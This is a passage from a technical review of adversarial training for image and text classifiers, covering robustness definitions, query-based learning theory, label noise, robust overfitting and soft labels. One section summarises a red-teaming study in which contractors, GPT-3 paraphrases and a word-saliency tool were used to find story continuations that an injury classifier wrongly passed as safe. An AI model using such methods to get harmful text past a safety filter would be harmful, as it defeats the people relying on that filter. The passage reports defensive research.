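DFAL is the best support for the comparison with active learning, because it suggests that an attack on the current model can find images whose labels are worth having. But whether it needs fewer labels depends on people looking at the clean image and naming a class the learner didn't know. The perturbed copy gets that label without anyone looking at it, as in adversarial training.

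## What would genuine label queries add?

If a person labelled every adversarial example, their labels would usually match the ones copied from the clean images. The labels would differ where the perturbation had changed the input's true class. Which label the classifier should learn in those cases depends on how robustness is defined, and learning theorists use two definitions.

### Two definitions of robustness

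Let $c(x)$ be the true class of an input, $h(x)$ the classifier's answer and $B_\varepsilon(x)$ the ball around $x$. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, distinguish two kinds of robust error. The *constant-in-the-ball* error is the chance that some point in the ball gets an answer other than the clean input's label:

$$R_C(h)=\Pr_x\big[\exists z\in B_\varepsilon(x):\ h(z)\ne c(x)\big].$$

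The *exact-in-the-ball* error compares the answer at each point with the true class of that same point:

$$R_E(h)=\Pr_x\big[\exists z\in B_\varepsilon(x):\ h(z)\ne c(z)\big].$$

If the true class never changes inside a ball, then $c(z)=c(x)$ and the two errors are equal. The two definitions conflict when the ball crosses a true class boundary. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with class A below 0.5 and class B above it, and take a clean example at 0.4 with a budget of 0.3. The ball runs from 0.1 to 0.7. At 0.6, the first definition requires the answer A and the second requires B, so no classifier satisfies both, and the true rule fails the first. Adversarial training uses the first definition, because an attack that moves the example to 0.6 keeps the label A. If there is also a clean example of class B at 0.6, no classifier can satisfy even the first definition, since the copied labels require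 both A and B everywhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

Much of the theory uses inputs made of $n$ bits, with the budget as the number of bits that an attacker may flip. A *conjunction* is a rule that says yes only if certain bits have certain values, for instance "bits 1, 2 and 3 are all 1". Suppose this is the true rule, the inputs are uniformly random and the attacker may flip one bit:

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Constant-in-the-ball error | Exact-in-the-ball error |
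|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "no" | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

One flip can change the true rule's answer when the three bits are all 1 (an eighth of inputs) or contain exactly one 0 (three eighths), so under the first definition the true rule fails on half of all inputs. A classifier that always answers "no" fails only on the eighth where "no" is wrong, because flips never change its answer. This useless classifier therefore has a lower error rate than the true rule. In the doctoral thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) proved that the same happens for every conjunction that requires only 1s, given uniform inputs and one flip.

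The thesis recommends choosing the definition to suit the problem. The constant definition is reasonable when the classes lie far apart, as boats and dogs do in CIFAR-10. The exact definition is better when many inputs lie near a boundary, as with handwritten digits, where a small change can turn a 3 into an 8.

A labeller can add information only if the goal is exact-in-the-ball robustness. Checking the constant-in-the-ball condition at a perturbed point requires only the clean label and the classifier's own answer, and the learner already has both. Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that label requests near the training examples are unnecessary under the constant-in-the-ball definition.

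### One label at a time

In a *local membership query*, a learner requests the true class of a point it chooses near a training example. This is the closest formal counterpart to a model that requests labels on new points. Gourdeau and colleagues studied how much these queries help a learner find a conjunction when the inputs are uniformly random bits and the goal is exact-in-the-ball robustness.

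Without queries, the amount of data needed stays polynomial in $n$ only while the budget grows no faster than $\log n$. This limit is the *robustness threshold* of conjunctions. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that local membership queries do not raise it, even if the learner can query points at any distance from the training examples. For any budget $\varepsilon$ between 2 and $n/4$ bits, a learner that sees $2^\varepsilon$ random examples and makes $2^{\varepsilon-1}$ queries still has an expected robust error above 5% on some conjunction. The result also holds for every class that includes the conjunctions, such as linear classifiers.

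Labels help little even if the learner knows which 20 bits matter. It still doesn't know the value that the rule requires of each, and only one of the $2^{20}$ possible patterns, about a million, gives a yes. Each "no" rules out a single pattern, so 1,024 random examples and 512 queries that all come back "no" rule out at most 1,536. Like random noise, the queries are very unlikely to hit the one pattern that gives a yes. This doesn't matter for ordinary accuracy, because a classifier that always predicts no is wrong on about one input in a million. But an attacker who may flip 10 bits can reach the yes pattern from any input that matches it on at least half of the 20 bits, and 59% of all inputs do.

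Label queries are enough to learn some other rules. A *parity* rule outputs 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, so flipping any one of those bits changes the answer. As Gourdeau notes, a learner can take one training example, ask for the label after flipping each of the $n$ bits in turn, and work out the whole rule from the answers. Flipping a single bit is the smallest possible change, and here it can change the true class, whereas copying labels to perturbed examples assumes that it never does.

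### Asking for a counterexample

Gourdeau and colleagues therefore introduced a stronger query, the *local equivalence query*. The learner submits its current classifier and a training example. It receives either confirmation that the classifier is correct everywhere within a given radius of that example or a point there where it is wrong. In the 20-bit problem, a learner could submit the classifier that always outputs no, with a query radius of 10. For 59% of training examples, the reply would be an input containing the hidden pattern, so one reply would replace a search through a million possibilities.

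A four-bit example shows how the method for conjunctions works. Suppose the true rule is "bits 1 and 2 are both 1", the budget and the query radius are both 2, and the only training example is 0000, labelled "no".

1. The learner starts with every possible condition at once: each bit must be 1 and must also be 0. No input can meet these conditions, so this classifier always says no.
2. It submits this classifier at 0000. Within two flips, the truth says yes only at 1100, so the reply is the counterexample 1100.
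3. The learner deletes every condition that 1100 violates. What remains is "bits 1 and 2 are 1, and bits 3 and 4 are 0".
4. It submits the new classifier at 0000. Within two flips, this classifier also says yes only at 1100, so the reply confirms that it agrees with the truth.

The learner hasn't found the true rule, because its classifier still gets 1110 wrong, but the attacker can't reach that input, which is three flips from 0000. In general, the conditions that the learner keeps always include the true ones, so its classifier can err only by labelling a yes input as no. Every counterexample is therefore a yes input, and it removes at least one condition. With $m$ training examples, the learner needs at most $m+2n$ queries, and $m$ only has to grow in proportion to $n$. For 100 bits and 1,000 examples, that is at most 1,200 queries.

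This guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning it holds for any input distribution, provided that training and test inputs come from the same one. The thesis includes a proof that, with random examples alone and no queries, no non-trivial class of rules allows distribution-free robust learning in the exact sense, even if the attacker can flip only one bit.

The query radius has to match the budget, though. Suppose the attacker's budget stays at 2 in the four-bit example but the query radius drops to 1. The true label is no at 0000 and at all four of its neighbours, so the first query confirms the classifier that always outputs no, and the attacker can still reach 1100, where that classifier is wrong. Now suppose the true rule might instead be "bits 1, 2 and 3 are all 1". The two rules agree everywhere within one flip of 0000 but disagree at 1100. If every input the learner sees is 0000, no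 number of queries can distinguish them, and if a coin toss picks the true rule, any classifier the learner chooses has an expected robust error of at least one half. Gourdeau and colleagues generalise this argument to a proof for conjunctions and all richer classes.

Another obstacle with real-valued inputs is that the number of queries has no limit, even when the task is only to locate a boundary on a line. However close the learner's guess is, a counterexample can lie in the remaining gap. Gourdeau and colleagues avoid this by requiring that, within a distance $\tau$ of each counterexample, the classifier and the true labelling each assign a single label, and that the two labels differ. For linear classifiers on inputs whose Euclidean length, including the perturbation, is at most $B$, about $B^2/\tau^2$ queries per training example are then enough. With $B=10$ and $\tau=0.1$, that is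 10,000.

### The perfect attack oracle

Adversarial training also receives counterexamples, but of a different kind. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied an idealised attack that they call a *perfect attack oracle*. Given a classifier $h$ and a labelled example $(x,y)$, it either confirms that $h(z)=y$ for every permitted perturbation $z$ of $x$, or returns a permitted $z$ for which $h(z)\ne y$.

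A local equivalence query compares $h(z)$ with the true class of $z$, whereas the perfect attack oracle compares it with the label of $x$. In the four-bit example with a budget of 2, the two give opposite replies. The perfect attack oracle finds no error at 0000 in the classifier that always outputs "no". If the learner submits the true rule instead, the oracle returns 1100 as a successful attack, and training on that point with the copied label "no" would move the classifier away from the true rule. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that this kind of counterexample can reduce ordinary accuracy.

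Montasser and colleagues' basic algorithm, CycleRobust, closely resembles adversarial training. It calls the oracle on each training example. Whenever the oracle returns a perturbed point, the algorithm stores it under the clean example's label and updates the classifier. It stops after a full pass in which no attack succeeds. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it keeps all the earlier perturbed points and relies on an attack that always finds a successful perturbation if one exists.

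These differences allow a proof that the classifier will also be robust on new examples. The proof assumes that some classifier in the class under study has no constant-in-the-ball error. It uses the *Littlestone dimension* $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time and the learner is shown the correct label after each. Every pass except the last contains at least one mistake, so there are at most $d+1$ passes. The number of training examples needed is proportional to $d$. Montasser and colleagues also give a more complicated algorithm that can need far fewer examples but makes many more calls to the oracle.

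The oracle gives the learner no information about true classes. In Montasser and colleagues' setting, the learner doesn't know in advance which perturbations are permitted, and each successful attack reveals one. In ordinary adversarial training, whoever runs the training has already specified the ball, so an attack only saves the work of checking all of it.

FGSM and PGD are imperfect versions of this oracle because they can miss damaging perturbations. Montasser and colleagues note that nobody has proved that adversarial training with such attacks generalises, even to later perturbations from the same attack. They offer another algorithm for imperfect attacks, but its guarantee covers only future attacks by the same attacker, and only if that attacker doesn't adapt.

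Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that one could also approximate local equivalence queries, given an adversary that finds points where the classifier disagrees with the truth. For images or text, this would generally take an attack to propose counterexamples and a person to judge whether the classifier has really made a mistake on each one. The attack is needed because nobody can inspect every picture in a ball to confirm that the classifier is right throughout.

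### Asking how much noise an image can take

A person can judge how far to trust the copied label of a perturbed image, rather than name the image's class. Ning, Tao and colleagues (2021) built an active-learning method around this judgement in *Improving Model Robustness by Adaptively Correcting Perturbation Levels with Active Queries*. They started from training on Gaussian noise, which usually applies the same noise level $\sigma$ to every image. A level that leaves a sharp picture of a large object recognisable may make a blurry picture unrecognisable, and the blurry picture's copied label is then misleading.

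Their method chooses which images to ask about by adding noise to each training image 50 times and comparing the network's 50 predictions. Widely scattered predictions suggest that the noise is too strong for that image, and unanimous ones suggest that it is too weak. Each round selects a batch of images (100 on CIFAR-10) from both extremes. The annotator sees versions of each selected image with the noise level $\sigma$ rising from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.01, and picks the one whose content is only just recognisable. Training then uses that noise level for the image and keeps its original label.

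Ning and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and on a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption. They added the human corrections to two existing methods, one with a fixed noise level and one in which the model adjusts the level for each image according to what it can already classify:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on Gaussian noise | Average over 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
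| Ordinary | 95.1% | 43.2% | 74.2% |
| Fixed noise level | 94.9% | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| Fixed level, then corrected | 94.8% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Level set by the model | 86.4% | 82.8% | 71.2% |
| Level set by the model, then corrected | 94.8% | 86.7% | 83.3% |

The corrections helped most where the model had set the levels itself. They recovered eight points of clean accuracy and raised average accuracy on the corruptions by twelve. In the same comparison, the gain on the corruptions was only 0.3 points for MNIST and 3.4 points for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Corrections for randomly chosen images also improved robustness, but choosing images by how much the predictions varied gave higher accuracy for the same number of queries.

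These experiments use random corruptions, so the answers would not carry over directly to attacks. A person who can read a digit through noise has judged one typical perturbation, whereas an adversarial budget has to be safe for the worst perturbation in the ball. On an MNIST image, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.2$ has a Euclidean length of about 5.6. A deliberate change of the same length could turn 31 pixels from black to white, which is probably enough to close the gaps in a 3 and make it an 8. Ning and colleagues leave the extension to adversarial perturbations for future work. For an attack budget, the annotator would have to judge how far an image can move in *any* direction before its class changes, which is harder.

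### People who write and label the attacks

In language tasks, people have both written and labelled adversarial examples. A sentence has no natural ball of small changes around it, and changing one word can reverse its meaning, so copying the original label to the changed example is less safe than it is for images. For Adversarial NLI, a data set about whether one statement follows from another, people wrote examples to defeat a model. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained on such examples in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, aiming to make failures as rare as possible.

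Their task was to continue a story without injuring anybody. A language model wrote a sentence to follow three sentences of fan fiction, and a classifier blocked the sentence if it seemed to introduce an injury. The failure that mattered was an injurious sentence that the classifier let through. Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on 166,210 ordinary snippets, each consisting of a story opening and its continuation, and then attacked it in three rounds:

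1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand. They could submit one if they believed it was injurious and the classifier gave it a score below 0.05.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted as safe.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and offered replacements, sorted by how much each would lower it.

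After each round, human labellers judged the new snippets, and a new classifier was trained on all the data so far. The tool in the third round gave people some of the gradient information that FGSM uses, but a person still decided whether the resulting snippet described an injury.

The labellers' verdicts show how badly a copied label could have done here:

| Training snippets | Number | Labelled injurious |
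|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The contractors were supposed to submit only injurious text, yet the labellers called fewer than half of the handwritten snippets injurious. Giving every successful attack its author's intended label would have been wrong, or at least open to dispute, for most of these snippets. The labellers called an even smaller share of the paraphrases injurious, probably partly because of how the paraphrases were selected. If a paraphrase is no longer injurious, the classifier correctly accepts it and it stays in the collection. Searching for text that a classifier accepts therefore finds both the classifier's mistakes and text whose true label has changed, and only a labeller can tell them apart.

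Ziegler and colleagues measured robustness by timing contractors as they looked for new failures. All the classifiers compared were trained on the same number of snippets, with adversarial snippets replacing some ordinary ones.

| Classifier | Minutes per failure, without the tool | Minutes per failure, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 | 13 |
| After all three rounds | 44 | 26 |

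Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, to 44 minutes (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). The failures people still found were less egregious, and more of them involved implied or indirect injuries. But the attackers worked in the same way as during training, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would resist a new kind of attack.

Adversarial training brought no visible improvement on ordinary text. With a very strict threshold, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious test snippets both before and after the training. The classifier also blocked about a quarter of the harmless snippets, although this barely affected human raters' judgements of the quality of the stories that got through.

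Human labels are expensive at this scale. The three rounds produced about 19,000 adversarial snippets for training, far fewer than the millions of adversarial images in a typical CIFAR-10 run. Ziegler and colleagues assume that people can check tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions once the model is in use. Their labellers therefore worked between rounds, and the next classifier trained repeatedly on the snippets they had labelled. They could not have supplied new labels at every weight update, which is possible when each adversarial example simply copies the label of the original.

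In the theory's terms, this procedure is closer to an equivalence query than to the perfect attack oracle, since one person proposes a counterexample and others check it against the truth. But Ziegler and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the same snippets with the attackers' intended labels. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the doubling in search time came from the new labels and how much from the new text.

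## Are the copied labels correct?

A perturbation can make a copied label wrong in two ways. It can change the image's class, as when a 3 becomes an 8 but keeps the label "3". It can also leave the most likely class unchanged but make it less certain. Suppose 95 people in 100 would call a clean photograph a cat, but only 80 would do so after the attack. "Cat" is still the best single label, but training on it pushes the network towards complete certainty about a picture that no longer justifies it. The two definitions of robustness disagree in the cases where the class changes. The shifted probabilities are the basis of one explanation for why networks often become less robust when adversarial training goes on too long.

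### Digits that change class within the budget

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to change what people see in MNIST images without exceeding the perturbation budget. Their attack uses no model. For each test digit, they searched for images of other classes, rotated and shifted these slightly, and picked the one closest to the test digit. They moved the digit's pixels towards that image by up to 0.3 or 0.4. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

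Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with an equal number of untouched ones. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a class other than the original:

| Largest change per pixel | Successful automatic attacks | Successful changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

When the number of changed pixels was limited, 55 of 100 attacks succeeded, and changing about 25 of the 784 pixels was typically enough. Carelessness doesn't explain these results, because everyone gave the same answer for 98 of 100 untouched digits.

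Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, so for at least a fifth of the test digits, the ball contains an image that most people would put in another class. Of the 21 automatically altered digits whose class had changed at that budget, the network gave none the label people chose, while an ordinary network did so for a third. Networks did worse as the training budget increased, and even one trained with a budget of 0.2 was less likely than an ordinary network to assign the new class to digits altered by 0.3 or more.

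One of the tested defences has a proof that it classifies at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits altered that much by the automatic attack, the model gave the original label 96% of the time and matched people's labels 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is valid, but it treats the original label as correct for every change within the 0.4 limit.

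These numbers show that the ball contains images for which the copied label is wrong, but they don't measure how often training uses one. A training attack such as PGD searches for the point with the highest loss, while the people in this study labelled specially constructed digits instead of PGD's output.

### Copied labels can be consistent and still wrong

In the same year, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues published more reassuring measurements in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They computed the distance between the closest images with different labels in several standard data sets. If that distance is more than twice the budget, no two balls with different labels overlap, and some classifier can fit every copied label. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair was about 0.21 apart in the max norm, while twice the usual budget is 0.063. In MNIST, the closest pair was about 0.74 apart,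 so balls with different labels don't overlap even at a budget of 0.3.

But Tramèr and colleagues also changed the class of many digits with a budget of 0.3. The two findings are compatible, because separation only guarantees that copied labels don't contradict each other. In the earlier example, with class A at 0 on a line, class B at 1 and a budget of 0.3, the balls are 0.4 apart. If the true boundary is at 0.25, points between 0.25 and 0.3 are still labelled A although they belong to B, and no other training example is close enough to give them a conflicting label.

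Something similar probably happens on MNIST. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an infinitely large version of the data set might not contain the altered digits. A network can therefore learn the wrong labels around its training images without losing accuracy on ordinary test images. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks agreed with people more often, but at large budgets they still agreed less often than an ordinary network did.

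### What people see in attacked photographs

Copied labels should be more reliable for photographs than for MNIST digits, because the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about a tenth of the MNIST budget. The CIFAR-10 studies that Tramèr and colleagues cite found changes of class at 25/255 and 32/255, three to four times the usual budget.

People can often see a change of 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. People detected attacks of 8/255 more than 80% of the time and almost always missed attacks of 1/255. This doesn't show that the copied labels were wrong, because a person can notice that a photograph has been altered and still see the same species of bird.

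In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the labels more directly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks. They showed people attacked images that had fooled this network and estimated that human accuracy under the same attack would level off near 90%, which they attributed to attacked images that no longer fit their original labels. The human study was small, but it suggests that up to a tenth of copied labels may be wrong at the usual limit on perturbation size, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. Attacks on weaker networks may not need to change the image's content as much.

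The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 collection gets 75.28% of attacked images right. If people would get about 90% right, then bad labels account for at most ten of the model's 25 points of error, and the other 15 come from images that people can still recognise.

### Label noise when the best answer stays the same

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) studied attacks that shift the class probabilities in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. They treat the true class of an image $x$ as a random draw from a distribution $P(Y|x)$. One can picture this as the answers of many people, or as the classes of many images that look nearly the same. The attack replaces $x$ with $x'$, whose distribution is $P(Y'|x')$, but the copied label still comes from $P(Y|x)$.

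They measure the gap between two such distributions by their *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the probabilities of cat, dog and fox change from 90%, 5% and 5% to 70%, 20% and 10%, the distance is half of $20+15+5$ points, or 20%. A label drawn from the old distribution must differ from one drawn from the new one at least 20% of the time. The share of wrong labels in a training set is therefore at least the average distance, minus a small allowance for chance. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 0.6 percentage points.

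In their simplest example, every training image is the same and certainly belongs to class $y$. An attack reduces the probability of $y$ to 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining classes. Every copied label is still the most likely class, but about 10% of the labels are wrong under this definition, because a tenth of the perturbed images would belong to other classes. A slight shift causes a lot of label noise because it affects every image. The 10% is assumed for the example, not measured on a real data set.

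For an ideal attack that follows the gradient of the true probabilities, they prove that the label noise $p_e$ satisfies, with probability $1-\delta$,

$$p_e\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(\frac{(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_M}{2}\Big)-a.$$

The term $a=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ allows for chance with $N$ examples, and $q$ is the *data quality*, the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images. $L$ limits how fast the true probability of the label can change as the image changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability within the ball.

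The first term in the brackets comes from the slope of that probability. The probability reaches 1 at some point, where its slope is zero. If a clean image has a probability of only 0.7, it must lie at least $0.3/L$ away from that point, and the slope grows by at least $\sigma_m$ per unit of distance. So the slope at an ambiguous image is never zero, and the attack can lower the probability further. The second term allows for the slope changing during the attack.

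For small budgets, the bound grows with $\varepsilon$ and with the ambiguity of the data, $1-q$. It probably gives no useful number for real images, because an image with thousands of pixel values surely has some direction in which changes hardly affect its class. This makes $\sigma_m$ almost zero and the bound negative. A second theorem covers attacks on a real network, but it requires the network's predictions to be close to the true probabilities and subtracts further error terms. The theory is useful because it predicts that label noise should be worst with large budgets and ambiguous images.

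### Robust overfitting

That prediction matters because of *robust overfitting*, which Rice, Wong and Kolter described in 2020 in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. Accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training images but starts to fall on test images, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate. In one CIFAR-10 run by Dong and colleagues, robust test accuracy peaked at 47.35% and ended at 41.42%, while clean accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91%. Rice, Wong and Kolter tried several standard remedies, including penalties on the weights, and none did better than stopping training early.

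Label noise would explain this. A network can fit wrong labels only by memorising individual images, which doesn't help it with new ones. Ordinary training on data with many wrong labels can also show *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued adversarial training far beyond the usual point. The robust test error of a fairly large network fell again after about 1,000 passes through the data.

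To test whether the changing attack causes the overfitting, they fixed the perturbations before training. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, perturbed each one once by attacking an adversarially trained network, kept the copied labels, and trained a new network on the result in the ordinary way. At a budget such as 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. It didn't overfit on the same images without perturbations, or with Gaussian noise, even at 80/255, a level they chose to make the test error comparable.

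So robust overfitting doesn't require an attack that adapts to the network during training, and large perturbations alone don't cause it. The comparison with Gaussian noise is weaker evidence about the labels. Unlike noise, an attack systematically pushes images towards other classes, and a network might overfit to those patterns even if people would still agree with every label. Relabelling the fixed set would have tested this, but the experiment kept the copied labels.

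The other two predictions also held. Overfitting disappeared at small budgets and when the training set contained only high-quality images. Dong and colleagues selected these as the images whose labels an ensemble of adversarially trained networks predicted most confidently. They may be the least ambiguous images, but they are also the easiest for such networks, so difficulty could explain the result just as well.

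### Replacing the copied label

If the copied label is too confident, one can replace it with a *soft label*, a set of probabilities for all the classes. Dong and colleagues obtain theirs in three steps:

1. Train a network adversarially in the usual way.
2. Adjust its predictions so that they fit attacked validation images as well as possible.
3. Train a second network adversarially, with the first network's adjusted predictions on the perturbed images as targets.

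The adjustment has two settings. A *temperature* $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a mixing weight $\lambda$ combines them with the copied label:

$$\text{target}=\lambda\,f_{\hat\theta}(x';T)+(1-\lambda)\,(\text{copied label}),$$

where $f_{\hat\theta}$ is the first network. On CIFAR-10, the procedure chose $T=1.47$ and $\lambda=0.8$. If the softened prediction for an attacked cat is 60% cat and 30% dog, the target is then 68% cat and 24% dog. Unlike in virtual adversarial training, the target depends on the perturbed image itself.

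The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, at the best point in training and at the end:

| Data set and labels | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, copied | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| CIFAR-10, soft with preset $T=2$, $\lambda=0.5$ | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| CIFAR-10, soft and recalibrated | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100, copied | 24.79% | 19.75% |
| CIFAR-100, soft and recalibrated | 26.36% | 26.24% |
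| Tiny ImageNet, copied | 17.20% | 15.40% |
| Tiny ImageNet, soft and recalibrated | 18.29% | 18.39% |

Recalibrated soft labels nearly eliminated robust overfitting on all three data sets. On CIFAR-10, they raised the final accuracy by 7.4 points and the best accuracy by 1.7. Someone who already stops training at the right time would therefore gain only 1.7 points.

The results for TRADES, which never attaches the copied label to a perturbed point, fit the same explanation. Its accuracy fell only 3.0 points from its best to its last, about half the drop for ordinary adversarial training, and soft labels raised its best accuracy by just 0.25 points. But TRADES still overfits without copying labels, so copying can't be the whole cause of overfitting.

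It is also doubtful that the soft labels are the true probabilities. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment improves the predictions only on average, not for each image. The validation images also keep their original labels after the attack, so fitting predictions to those labels corrects the first network's overconfidence about copied labels but can't show what people would see in the attacked images.

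### Better labels or less confident ones?

Soft labels might help even if they are no more accurate than copied ones, because they regularise the network by stopping it from becoming completely certain about every training image. One way to test whether accuracy or regularisation explains the benefit is to make the labels deliberately less accurate.

In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) switched a random share of the training labels to wrong classes, with a new selection in every pass through the data. They began with 5% and raised the share whenever robust accuracy on validation images fell, up to 60%. Even at 60%, each image keeps its original label in 40% of the passes and gets each of the nine wrong labels in fewer than 7%, so the original label remains the most common.

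They compared this with *label smoothing*, which takes a fixed amount of probability from the original label and spreads it evenly over the other classes. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was:

| Labels | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 48.09% | 43.30% |
| Smoothed by 10% in the weight update | 48.60% | 43.44% |
| Smoothed by 10% in the attack and the update | 48.44% | 44.59% |
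| Smoothed by an increasing amount | 48.68% | 45.23% |
| Randomly switched | 48.74% | 47.93% |

The switched labels removed most of the overfitting, even though they are certainly worse than the copied ones. This makes sense if the main cause of robust overfitting is memorisation, because a network can't memorise labels that keep changing. It is hard to explain by incorrect labels alone.

The benefit came from switching labels in the weight update. When Zhang and colleagues switched them only in the attack, robust accuracy fell. An attack that tries to raise the loss for a wrong label tends to push the image deeper into its own class. The image is then about as easy to classify as a clean one, so training on it adds little robustness.

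Averaged over many passes, random switching gives the same target as smoothing, but smoothing did much less to prevent overfitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that changing labels make the training data more varied, but say they can't yet fully explain the benefit. The weak result for smoothing is also some evidence for the soft labels. Soft labels are fixed too, yet even with preset values of $T$ and $\lambda$ they reduced the CIFAR-10 overfitting gap from 5.9 points to 2.4. Unlike smoothed labels, they put more probability on the classes that an attacked image resembles, which may be useful information. The training runs differ in other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

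#### Overfitting without label noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied a case in which every original label is correct. The inputs are vectors of independent standard normal numbers, and the true class is the sign of the first number. A *consistent* perturbation may change every number except the first, so it never changes the class. An *inconsistent* perturbation may change all of them. With a max-norm budget of 0.1, it can cross the true boundary whenever the first number lies between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. About 8% of inputs fall in this range, and their copied labels are wrong when the perturbation crosses the boundary.

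At this budget, linear classifiers trained with either kind of perturbation reached similar robust accuracy, and both overfitted. A penalty on the squared weights improved both. Robust overfitting therefore does not require label noise, and 8% label noise made hardly any difference here.

Donhauser and colleagues suggest that the overfitting comes from fitting every training example with as large a margin as possible. With more input dimensions than examples, the classifier does this by spreading weight over many irrelevant dimensions, and a max-norm attack can exploit all of them at once. A penalised classifier fits the hardest examples less closely and keeps more of its weight on the dimension that matters. They also saw robust overfitting in small neural networks, on MNIST 1s and 3s from which they had removed every image that was slow to learn. The result is therefore less likely to be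 peculiar to linear models, although label noise could still add to the overfitting in large image networks.

At large budgets, wrong copied labels even helped linear classifiers trained without a weight penalty. So many labels conflicted that no classifier could fit them all, which prevented the overfitting that occurred with correct labels. Randomly switching some labels had a similar effect. A well-chosen weight penalty still gave better robust accuracy than label noise without a penalty, which suggests that the noise acted as a crude regulariser.

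#### The hardest images

If ambiguous images receive the worst labels, most of the damage should come from a minority of the training set. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them in the course of training. They then removed the hardest or the easiest 10,000:

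| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Training on a fifth of the data set reduced robustness, although it improved clean accuracy. The timing suggests memorisation. Robust test accuracy began to fall just when the network started to classify the hard training images correctly under attack, while its accuracy on the easy ones hardly changed. Lee and colleagues found that a network trained without the 5,000 hardest images classified almost none of them correctly under attack, whereas a network trained on them reached up to 100% accuracy.

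They also gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, and robust accuracy stayed about the same. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest images reduced it steadily. The hard images' original labels were therefore no more useful for robustness than random ones. Since removing these images helped, the harm seems to come from forcing the network to fit them at all, whatever their labels.

Smoothing the labels of the hard images by 10% raised robust accuracy about as much as removing those images, and reduced clean accuracy less. Smoothing the labels of easy images lowered robust accuracy. This may be why smoothing all the labels had so little effect in the *NoiLIn* experiments, since the gain on hard images and the loss on easy ones would partly cancel. Smoothing spreads probability evenly over the wrong classes, whatever the picture shows, so it helps here by training the model to be less confident,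 not by describing the image better.

Most of this evidence suggests that soft labels prevent robust overfitting through regularisation, though their content may explain some of the 1.7-point gain in best accuracy on CIFAR-10. One could test this by keeping each soft label's probability for the original class and shuffling the rest among the other classes. The shuffled labels would be just as soft, but they would no longer indicate which other class the attacked image resembles. If robust accuracy stayed at 49%, the soft labels would be working purely as a regulariser.

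## When is adversarial training exactly the same as a penalty?

In a linear model, one can work out the worst perturbation by hand. Substituting it into the training objective replaces the attack with a norm of the weights, so adversarial training resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights. The two usually still differ, because the norm is inside the loss instead of added to it. But they match exactly for some linear models, and for binary classifiers of any form if the penalty is on the decision boundary instead of the weights.

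### Logistic regression

Logistic regression computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ and converts it into a probability. With labels $y=\pm1$, the *margin* of an example is $m=y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$.

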